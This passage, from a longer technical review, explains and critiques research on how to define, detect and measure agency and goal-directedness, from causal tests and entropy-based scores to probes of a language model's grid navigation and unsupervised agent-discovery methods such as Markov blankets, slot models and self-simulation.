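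Roman Leventov, in a critique of *Discovering Agents*, argues that some mechanisms cannot be changed at all, and that a mechanism known only through the behaviour it produces is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". Responding to such doubts, Everitt, who worked on the paper, said that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiment is useful mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't give an AI system a usable procedure for identifying the agents around it.

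### A rock, a thermostat and a frozen policy

The rock is an easy case because it does not respond to the pipe. A thermostat does respond to the temperature. Suppose someone replaces its heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room even colder. It does not adapt to the change in what its action does, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

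"Discovering Agents" applies the same test to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it will generally not adapt to changes in what its actions do, so the policy alone does not count as an agent. By this reasoning, any agency AlphaGo's network has presumably comes from its training.

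Living things raise the same issue. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's post, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers. Everitt answered that humans who had evolved in other surroundings would have other reflexes, so he attributed the decision to evolution, much as he traced the thermostat's agency to its designers. He contrasted both with "proper agents" such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Block similarly credited the wit of his conversation machine to its programmers.

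If the test includes the process that created an object, almost any artefact is part of some agent. A plumber who cut a rock to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and rock together would pass the test. Whether to include the creator depends on what one wants to predict. Knowing about the designer helps predict how next year's thermostat will differ, but not how an installed one will behave if someone swaps the heater.

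Language models are harder to classify. A language model's weights are usually fixed while people use it, like those of any frozen policy, but its behaviour can change with what is in its context window, the text it can take into account when it responds. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, so any classification is an inference from their definition.

Suppose a language model plays the mouse's game for 100 rounds in one conversation, and the experimenters reverse the slipping halfway through. If the model switches sides after a few failures, and does not respond to the position of the cheese in another run where its moves have no effect, it would seem to pass the test with its weights unchanged. One of the paper's examples, a bandit algorithm, supports this reading. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Its code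 need not change, but its choice in the second round depends on what happened in the first. The paper treats the choice in each round as the decision, and its method identifies the algorithm as an agent.

Telling the model that left and right are now reversed would be a weaker test, because the model might follow the hint without pursuing the cheese. Leventov points out that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event, so one round is harder to distinguish from a lasting change of mechanism for them than for the mouse. The same may be true of a language model that reasons about each result.

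MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A cold person can put on a coat at once, but a species takes many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They rank language models high on this scale because people can teach them some things in the prompt. On this view, a frozen policy and a language model in conversation differ mainly in how soon they can respond to a change.

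### Scoring goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes or a no. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives a number, which is how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random chance does. For a single decision with n options, it first assigns each option a probability that grows with its expected utility:

P(option) = exp(β × expected utility of the option) / the sum of the same term over all options

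The number β stands for how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best. This formula gives the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal. The score is

the highest value, over all β, of the average of log P(chosen option) − log(1/n)

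Suppose the mouse on the ice goes right in 90% of rounds. If finding the cheese is worth 1, going right has an expected utility of 0.7 and going left 0.3. The formula fits best when β is about 5.5, which gives going right a probability of 90%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.33, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is about 0.37.

If the ice were so slippery that the mouse ended up on either side with equal probability, both options would have the same expected utility. Every β would then predict a 50–50 choice, and the score would be 0 even if the mouse went right every time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Because β can be negative, a mouse that went left 90% of the time would also score 0.37 for the goal of finding cheese. The score indicates that the result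 was probably no accident, but only the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the terms and accounts for what each move makes possible later. In the 4 by 10 grid that MacDermott and colleagues used, a cliff runs along the top row and a wind sometimes blows the system towards it. The best policy for reaching a single target square scored 37.8. Its score for the true goal fell to 2.4 when one move in ten was random, and to 0.2 when half were. The first drop is probably so steep because the formula treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, whereas these policies were just as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

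Using the measure requires a goal or a set of candidate goals, a choice of outcomes to define them on, and the ability to run different policies in the environment. Past observations alone are not enough, and the calculation may be impractical in large environments. The choice of outcomes matters a great deal. For example, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative, because one can always invent a goal that fits a system's own actions.

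MacDermott and colleagues think their measure has an advantage over the causal test because it does not require labelling variables as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms identify a mouse as an agent only if the diagram includes mechanism variables. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on behaviour under current conditions, so a lucky outcome can produce a high score. If a modeller treated the size of the rock as a choice among ten sizes, of which only one blocks the pipe, the rock would get the maximum score of about 2.3. An experimenter who widened the pipe would quickly see the mistake. They suggest that measuring the score under interventions might solve this problem, but leave it to future work.

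The measure is also worse at separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects one variable only through a second, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position, so the mouse scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Terminal edges would show that it wants the position only to get the cheese. But the theorem also helps testers, because a system with plans for next week should already look goal-directed about tomorrow, so they need not wait a week to find evidence of a goal.

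### Looking inside a language model

A system may pursue a goal but fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows for this, but their method requires the observer to know the system's internal workings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate what a real model takes its surroundings to be. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes.

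The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves in mazes were right. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

Another experiment changed what one action led to. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. By the causal definition, which Arghal and colleagues do not apply, the model mostly adapted without being retrained. But the missing door was visible in the text, so the result could also be described as a fixed policy receiving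 a different input.

The useless key still influenced the model's moves. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In another set of grids, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who assumed that the model also wanted keys would have predicted these moves better than one who knew only the instructions.

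They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell what was in each square from the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Using activations from before the model started reasoning, the probe was right for about 70% of squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, but was poor at identifying walls. A simpler linear probe was right for only 39% of squares, at least in the 11 by 11 grids.

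For every move, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's choice with the best move on the map the probe had reconstructed. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two moves are often equally good in a grid, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). The reconstructed maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also made it easier for a move to count as right.

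A different probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These results suggest that the model had some information about its route before it wrote anything, although random guessing is an easy standard to beat because a path often continues in the same direction.

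To test whether this information guided the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read them, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The probes therefore show that those places contain information about the grid, but not that the model uses it there.

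### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out the correctness of the readings.

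Abel and colleagues use this in a broader argument. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To check each condition, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself does not settle. Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires choosing the causal variables, as with the thermometer. Deciding whether it adapts requires choosing which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the same input must be able to lead to a new output. Whether a language model adapts during a conversation or merely applies one fixed rule to a growing text depends on much the same choice.

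The best reply is that an answer can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on the frame, but two observers who state their frames can agree on every measurement. In the same way, people who agree on the variables and on what counts as a change can run the experiment and accept the result. The purpose of the test often narrows the choice of frame. Someone who worries that a recommendation system manipulates opinions has to include opinions in the model. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose between frames, but leave the details to later research.

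Some verdicts may also vary less between models than others. All three models of the thermometer contain an agent, though they differ in which variable is the decision. zac_kenton expects that simplifying a model will usually preserve whether it contains any agent, but not how many, and says there are no results on this yet. This must have limits, since a modeller who leaves out everything the agent cares about will not find the agent.

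Rajcic and Søgaard make the stronger claim that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is then equally good, so the measure of MacDermott and colleagues cannot distinguish searching from aimless wandering. In another, two mice look for the same cheese while watching each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

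There may still be a fact to discover in both examples. An experimenter can put cheese in the empty grid and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes, which is the kind of test Kenton and colleagues propose. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. The difficulty with the two mice is how much computation an answer takes.

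The objection about how finely to divide goals is harder to answer. An experimenter can test whether the mouse would accept a different cheese, or go for cheese it could eat only later. But finer distinctions always remain, so no finite series of experiments will reduce the possible goals to one. Predicting the mouse's behavior doesn't require settling on one, because goals that differ only in situations that never arise lead to the same predictions. Dennett's two observers, who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, are in a similar position.

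Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment provides little evidence about probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, who looked for one model's map and next moves in its activations while it worked.

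Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that such measures are useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. As an alternative, they propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour develops under different constraints. Researchers would not have to name a goal in advance, but they would still be changing a system's circumstances to see what it does differently.

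## Learners that find agents in unlabelled observations

The tests described so far start with a system that somebody has already picked out, such as a triangle, a mouse or a language model. A robot working among people and other robots would have to pick them out itself from unlabelled camera images or sensor readings. Most research on learners that share an environment avoids this problem.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several learners in one environment. Designers often include the other learners' positions directly in each learner's input. In the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, Muppidi (2025) points out that this makes training easier but prepares the learners poorly for a different number of agents, or for agents that behave in new ways.

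The simplest alternative is independent learning. Each learner uses a method designed for a single agent and treats the other learners as part of the environment. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such methods assume that the environment always works the same way, which is false when the others are learning too. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, keep meeting in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they block each other. At first B keeps right 90% of the time, so A learns to keep right. Then B switches to keeping left 90% of the time, perhaps because of what it has learned from other robots in the building. A's success rate drops from 90% to 10%, although neither the corridor nor A's policy has changed. If A averages over 100 meetings before the switch and 20 after it, keeping right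 still seems to work 77% of the time.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same point formally. A learner's expected reward can change while its own policy and the environment stay fixed, so the usual proofs that a single-agent method will settle on a good policy no longer hold. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that old experience loses its value as policies change, so learners need more experience and have more trouble telling which rewards their own actions earned. When one agent adapts to another, the other's best response changes in turn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. According to *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teammate that changes its policy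 causes the same trouble, even without a conflict of interest.

In independent learning, A by design does not recognise B as an agent, because it treats B as a fixed process. How much this hurts A's performance depends on whether B is helping A, hindering it or ignoring it. The method often works well anyway, and Muppidi calls one version a consistently strong baseline. A common remedy is to give each learner's critic, the part that predicts reward, access to every agent's observations and actions during training. This gives the critic a stable target, but only because the designers have again specified which parts of the environment are agents.

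### Predicting agents and choosing what to watch

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, was an early attempt to learn about other agents from behaviour alone. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences to predict their behaviour. The researchers trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had never encountered. One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

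In one experiment, agents moved through 11 by 11 grids with four objects, and each agent preferred one of them. A single past episode was often informative. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, it might only have been avoiding a longer walk, and ToMnet predicted that it would again take whatever was close.

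Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that were trained neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

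The best-known result concerns a false-belief task, in which the test-taker predicts what someone will do based on a belief the test-taker knows is wrong. In the classic version, Sally puts an object in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and children have to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to a required stopping point, and then headed back. When it reached the stopping point, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a 5 by 5 window around itself, so if the swap happened outside that window, it still headed for the old location.

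ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, but predicted that the agent would go to the wrong place. It learned to do this even when its training included no swaps. It was less accurate about where the agent's vision ended, and overestimated the effect of distant changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that watching competent agents with limited vision was enough for the network to learn this, and did not credit any special feature of the network.

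ToMnet did not have to find an agent in any of this, because each episode contained exactly one and the input included its every move. In the paper's first experiment, the "agents" moved at random with fixed probabilities, so anything the researchers presented counted as an agent. They left the question of whether something is animate to future work. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams and adds a profile of the observer to the input, because teammates' actions depend partly on the observer's.

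Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested whether a learner would come to watch animate things, which seem to be alive and to move or act of their own accord, without being told to. They placed a simulated robot in the middle of a room and let it choose only which way to turn. The four corners held featureless coloured spheres. In the main set-up, one sphere stayed still, one went back and forth, one wandered at random, and the fourth corner showed an animate behaviour. Depending on the run, a sphere there approached objects one after another, chased a second sphere, copied a second sphere's path after a delay, or hid when the robot looked at it and then peeped out.

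The robot's task was to learn to predict the spheres, and its reward for looking at something was

prediction error of an old model − prediction error of the current model

The "old model" was a running average of past versions, and its weights moved 0.05% of the way toward the current model's at each update. The reward is high only while predictions are improving. The motionless sphere soon yields no reward because both models predict it well, and the random sphere yields none because both predict it badly.

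A learner rewarded for prediction error itself, as in some earlier methods, stares at random motion indefinitely. This happened with all eight variants of the animate behaviours in a room where the other three corners held random spheres. That learner's final performance, measured as the inverse of its error, was 0.59 times that of a robot that turned at random. With the progress reward, performance was 13.8 times that of random turning in the same room and 7.8 times in the mixed room, compared with 2.5 and 2.2 times for the next best method.

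These ratios are averages with large standard errors (5.3 and 3.6 for the progress reward), and the performance plots show only the best five of ten runs. Even so, the robot clearly spent much more time looking at the animate spheres with the progress reward than with the other methods. It typically turned to them early and looked elsewhere once it could predict them.

That last detail shows that the reward depends on whether something is difficult but possible to learn. The robot would look just as readily at an unfamiliar machine with an intricate mechanism, and it would soon stop looking at a person with predictable habits. Some of the "animate" spheres were also close to being devices. The imitator, for instance, only repeated another sphere's path after a delay.

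Kim and colleagues gave the robot the exact position of every sphere in view and told it which spheres interacted. A separate network then predicted each interacting group. The team had first tried a single network for all the spheres, but it failed. Dividing the spheres into groups was therefore a large part of the solution, and the robot did not have to work out that division itself.

### Searching for a statistical boundary

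Correlations are one way to find such boundaries. Sánchez-Fibla, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2017), in *A correlational analysis of multiagent sensorimotor interactions*, simulated two robot arms facing each other, with a sliding object between them. They moved both arms at random for an hour and recorded points on the joints and on the object. The positions of neighbouring joints on an arm were correlated, and each arm's motor signals correlated with the speed of its own joints. A robot could in principle use such patterns to work out which points belong to its own body, which to another arm, and which to an object that moves only when pushed.

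The upper arm happened to push the object more often, and the object's position was correlated with that arm's joints. A method that grouped whatever moved together might therefore have counted the object as part of the arm.

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German AI alignment nonprofit aintelope, aims to find agents in complex systems "without assuming them in advance", according to *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Foresight Institute's page about his project for 2026. One hope is that regulators could use such a method to detect agents without relying on what the designers say about them.

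Zarncke's criterion is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from everything else. It divides all the variables in a dataset into four groups: internal states (I), sensors (S), actions (A) and everything external (E). For a robot vacuum cleaner, these might be its stored map, its bump sensor, its wheels and the furniture. The condition is

P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) × P(E′ | I, S, A)

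where I′ and E′ are the internal and external states one step later. If one already knows the vacuum cleaner's current map, sensor reading and wheel speeds, then finding out what happens next in the room reveals nothing more about what happens next in the map, and vice versa. Everything that passes between them has to go through the sensors and wheels.

No real boundary is this tight. Heat from the room, for example, would affect the vacuum cleaner's electronics without passing through a sensor. Zarncke therefore allows a small leak, ε. The leak is a quantity of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. His program searches a table of unlabelled measurements over time as follows:

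1. It discards variables that hardly change.
2. It calculates the mutual information between the remaining variables and groups them into a chosen number of clusters.
3. It tests whether each cluster satisfies the blanket condition to within ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and tries again.
5. It sorts each cluster's variables into internal states, sensors and actions, and treats the rest as external.

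Zarncke tried this on a simulation of several simple controllers in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program soon merged them into one. The fourth step makes this likely, because the program can only respond to information leaking between two clusters by using fewer, larger clusters. A higher ε would tolerate more interaction, but it would also make a misplaced boundary more likely to pass. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding agents, because an observer has least need to tell apart agents that never affect each other. Kenton and colleagues' causal algorithms merge agents that share a goal, whereas Zarncke's program would merge even rivals if they exchanged enough information.

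The program also treated solar panels in different places as a single agent. All of them responded to sunlight in the same way, so their internal states and outputs were always the same, and the cluster passed the blanket test. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later decided that it made sense. One description predicts all the panels as long as they behave identically. That description would no longer predict them all if a tree shaded one, and an engineer repairing that panel would want to know that it was separate.

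The program also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers so that their states changed more often. This allowed him to test the rest of the program, but the results are little evidence of how it would perform on real data, in which an alarm or an emergency brake may change state once a year.

A larger difficulty is that a system can have a boundary without having a goal. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a setting, and the rest of the house affects the setting only through the sensor and switch. It could therefore pass the blanket test as easily as a dog could. Zarncke suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to infer each cluster's goals afterwards, but he has not built this. Because that technique treats whatever it is applied to as an agent, it would find a goal for the thermostat too.

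He also suggests detecting when one agent models another by checking whether something in the first agent's memory helps predict the second agent's next action better than the rest of the first agent's state does. This, too, is only a proposal, and it would require recordings from inside both agents, which nobody can make for people. Zarncke acknowledges this and other obstacles. His program could put a boundary in the wrong place if the data omit a cause or if an agent learns something new during the recording. Language models pose a further difficulty because they may run on many computers at once and depend on human operators. He notes that people often settle such questions by prodding a thing to see whether it evades them, but his program only observes.

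### Slots and hidden actions

Moving agents are also a problem for any method that sorts fixed variables. When a dog crosses a camera's view, different pixels show the dog from one moment to the next, just as different cells make up a glider in the Game of Life. Muppidi's method, Variational Agent Discovery, starts from video and follows moving things with an existing technique that divides each image among a fixed number of "slots". Each slot is a list of numbers describing one part of the scene. The technique carries each slot over from frame to frame so that it keeps describing the same part.

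Ordinary slot models predict the next frame in the same way for every part of the scene. Muppidi adds the assumption that an unseen action causes each slot's change. The model has to work out these actions from the images, without ever receiving the true ones. Three components share the work:

- An inverse model compares a slot before and after a step and assigns a probability to each action that might explain the change.
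- A forward model predicts the slot's next state from its current state and the inferred action.
- A policy model gives the probability of each action before the result is known.

Training increases the following score for each slot:

expected log P(next slot | action, current slots) − KL(inferred actions ‖ policy)

The first term is high when the inferred action helps to predict what the slot will look like next. The second term uses KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so it penalises inferred actions that are unlikely under the policy. In Muppidi's illustration, the inverse model gives a move to the right a probability of 0.70, and the policy gives it 0.50. Across all five possible actions, the penalty is about 0.15. If the inverse model gave a move to the left a probability of 1, while the policy gave it 0.15, the penalty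 would be 1.9. The full objective adds the scores of all the slots and combines them with a term for how accurately the model predicts the pixels of the next frame.

The idea is that things with coherent policies will stand out from things that only obey physics. In the formula, the policy depends on what the slot currently contains, as a real agent's would. But Muppidi's program uses one learned list of action frequencies for every situation. The list can show that moves to the right are common, but not that the agent moves right whenever its goal is on the right. The second term therefore cannot reward a slot for behaving purposefully.

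Muppidi tested the model on three games, all using 64-by-64-pixel images and agents that played optimally. In the first, a red triangle in a 10-by-10 grid goes to a green box, and in the test it goes to a red key instead. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare onion dishes together, and the test turns the kitchen upside down. In the particle game, two circles spread out to cover two landmarks without colliding, and the test adds a third circle and a third landmark.

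Muppidi trained simple classifiers to predict each agent's true action or goal from the slots, to find out what the slots contained. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 runs, first in familiar conditions and then in new ones. The ordinary slot model is SAVi, which Muppidi's model builds on. For the particle game, the familiar figure is the mean for the two original circles, and the new figure is for the added circle.

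| Game | Reading | Random guess | Ordinary slots | Slots with hidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Action | 25 | 80, then 46 | 93, then 79 |
| Grid | Goal | 25 | 82, then 51 | 95, then 83 |
| Overcooked, first cook | Action | 20 | 69, then 50 | 81, then 72 |
| Overcooked, second cook | Action | 20 | 68, then 48 | 80, then 70 |
| Particles | Action | 20 | 65, then 48 | 82, then 76 |
| Particles | Goal | 33 | 74.5, then 58 | 86.5, then 84 |

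Muppidi's reported advantage of "up to 33%" is the 33-percentage-point difference in the first row, where accuracy with the new goal was 79% instead of 46%. Hidden actions helped in every game, and most when something was new. This comparison is fair because both models use slots and the same classifiers. Random guessing is a much weaker standard, since Muppidi ranked the slots by accuracy at each time step and reported the best ones, which raises both models' scores.

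The results show that the slots contain information about agents that the researcher has already identified. The true actions and goals came from the games, and the classifiers needed them to train and to find the best slot. The model infers an action for every slot, including one that contains a wall, so a robot using it would have a handful of slots and nothing to indicate which held an agent.

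Only the agents in these games move on their own, so a simple motion detector could have separated them from everything else. A ball rolling through the grid would have been a better test, because the inverse model could explain its path as a series of moves to the right.

Muppidi also inspected what each slot reconstructed. In the particle game, each circle had its own slot, including the circle that was new in the test. In Overcooked, one slot held the red cook and the onions, and another held the blue cook and the cooking pot. Muppidi takes this as a sign that the model groups things by behaviour as well as appearance. It could equally be a mistake about where the cook ends, like treating the sliding object as part of the robot arm that pushes it. Abel and colleagues would probably consider both groupings legitimate, as with the stick in a person's hand.

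Another experiment copied Gergely and Csibra's study of infants. Muppidi showed the model a red ball jumping over an obstacle to reach a green box, then removed the obstacle. The model's predicted images showed the ball taking the direct path, which the model had never been shown. The result is striking, but the thesis reports it for only one scene and doesn't measure how often it happened. The experiment also lacks the control that made the infant study convincing, in which infants first saw a jump that served no purpose. The model may therefore predict a straight path whenever nothing is in the way, even if the earlier jumps were unnecessary.

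Finally, Muppidi used the objective as an extra training signal in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Three agents played the particle game. One received images, and the other two received the exact positions of everything, including the first agent. The comparison agents had the same network design but trained without the extra signal. Muppidi reports gains of 21.8% in sample efficiency, measured by reward early in training, and 7.6% in final performance. All three agents improved, but they shared much of their reward, so their gains are not independent.

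It is unclear whether recognising agents contributed to the gain, because predicting the next image helps any network that has to learn from pixels. Muppidi did not test whether the trained agents coped better when another agent changed its policy or when the number of agents changed, the problems that motivated the method.

### Using oneself as the template

In the particle game, Muppidi found single numbers in the slots that took similar values whenever any of the three circles made a certain move. One marked moves to the right, for example, and another marked moves up. Muppidi compares them to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. The design may explain the pattern, because the same inverse model infers the actions from every slot, which is easier when the slots encode moves in the same way.

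According to simulation theory, people understand others by using their own decision-making, as if they were in the other's place, rather than by applying a separate theory about minds. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) turned this idea into a method for finding agents. They point out that any physical event could in principle be an agent's doing, and that it takes a lot of knowledge about apples and agents to rule out that an apple wanted to fall off the table. An AI system trained to pursue goals already has some knowledge about agents, because it has its own way of making decisions. They propose that it should treat a part of its environment as an agent if a variation on its own decision-making predicts that part's behaviour well.

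Their system starts as a copy of a network that has already learned to play a game. This network has an encoder, which turns an observation into an internal state, a transition model, which predicts the state that each action would lead to, and a value network, which estimates how much future reward each action would bring. The system then watches another player and tries to predict what will happen next:

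1. It encodes the current observation as the other player might perceive it.
2. It predicts the next state for every action that the player could take.
3. It estimates how much the player would value each action and converts these values into probabilities.
4. It combines the predicted states, weighted by those probabilities, and compares the result with what actually happens.

Training reduces the loss

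prediction error + 10 × entropy + 100 × change in encoder + 1,000 × change in transition model + 1,000 × change in value network

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions, so this term pushes the system to concentrate probability on one action. The last three terms measure how far the weights have moved from those of the original player. They keep the system's way of choosing actions close to the original, so it has to account for its observations with small changes to what it values.

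A simplified case shows how this favours a purposeful player over a random one. Suppose there are four possible moves, and the system assigns a probability of 0.85 to moving left and 0.05 to each of the others. The entropy is about 0.59. If the figure usually goes left, this forecast is accurate and incurs a low penalty. If the figure moves at random, the most accurate forecast is 0.25 for every move, which has an entropy of 1.39. The system must then either accept the higher penalty or predict one move with high probability and usually be wrong.

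Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on a 15 by 15 grid. The original network had learned a food game, in which a player earns 1 point for each of three food items and loses 0.01 for every step. The player to be imitated, called the expert, had learned a different game, with 1 point for reaching the lower-left edge and the same penalty per step. They also added a decoy that wandered at random. The system saw the positions on the grid but not the expert's actions or rewards. After watching, it had to play the edge game itself.

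Over five runs, the system did far better after 35 episodes than a random walk and came close to the expert's score. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it had "implicitly solved the task of agency detection", because it could not have learned to imitate the expert without recognising that the decoy's movements did not help prediction.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The system never outputs which of the two figures is an agent, or the probability that either one is. The experiment measures only the system's score in the edge game, and it may be able to score well without telling the figures apart. A random walk has no preferred direction, while the expert keeps heading for the lower-left edge, so a learner that lumped all the movement together would still find a drift towards that edge, and following the drift would earn the point.

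Even if the system did separate the two, a random walk is an easy decoy. It is hard to predict by any method, so a learner that ignored whatever it could not predict would discard it without any notion of agency. A predictable object with no goal would be a harder decoy, like the sphere that moved back and forth in the room Kim and colleagues built. A ball that always rolled to the upper-right corner would be harder still, since the system might well conclude that the ball valued that corner and learn to go there itself.

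The paper also reports no run in which the system started without the food game. That comparison would show whether the system's own decision-making helped, since a network with random starting weights might also have learned to head for the edge.

A more general risk of using oneself as a template is that the system might miss an agent with other abilities or a different way of deciding, and might mistake anything that happens to move as it would for an agent. The expert had the same network design as the original player and moved around a similar grid, so the system was looking for something very like itself. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a similar player by hand and did not test how performance falls as the two become less alike. They also say the system still needs to be tried with several agents at once, limited vision and changing policies. Changing policies are normal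 in multi-agent learning. ToMnet is less exposed to this risk because it does not need to be able to behave like the agents it predicts, though it does need to have seen similar agents in training.

### What each learner has to be given

None of these learners starts from nothing. The table lists what the researchers supplied and what the learner then had to work out.

| Work | Supplied in advance | Left to the learner |
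|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | One agent, its every move and the whole grid | What the agent prefers, what it can see and what it will do |
| Kim and colleagues | The position of each visible sphere, and which spheres interact | Which spheres are worth watching |
| Zarncke | Measurements of everything, including the inside of each agent, and a limit on leaks | Which variables belong together |
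| Muppidi | The number of slots and of possible actions, and scenes in which only agents move by themselves | Which parts of the image belong together, and which actions explain their changes |
| Kuhn and colleagues | The whole grid, and a trained player similar to the one observed | Which movements to imitate, and what the other player values |

Zarncke's program needs the least knowledge about what agents are like, but the most data about the particular system. Such data may exist for a simulation, or for an AI system that a company runs on its own computers. A robot that meets a stranger can observe the stranger only from the outside, like Muppidi's model, so it needs stronger assumptions to make up for what it cannot measure.

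Most of the progress has been in finding the boundaries between things and in predicting what a known agent will do. No learner in the table explicitly assesses whether a thing has goals at all. Orseau and colleagues' test does, but only for a system that someone has already picked out. The two kinds of method could be combined, with a slot model following each thing in a video and passing its path to the test.

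Any errors in the slots' boundaries would carry over to the test. In the kitchen game, the test would check whether a cook and some onions together had a goal.

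## What each mistake costs when the other side may help, hinder or ignore

The harm from misjudging a thing depends partly on what that thing would do. A learner can often safely ignore a bystander, but not an opponent who studies how the learner plays. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) ask how a learner could tell from data whether its environment is helping it, working against it or ignoring it.

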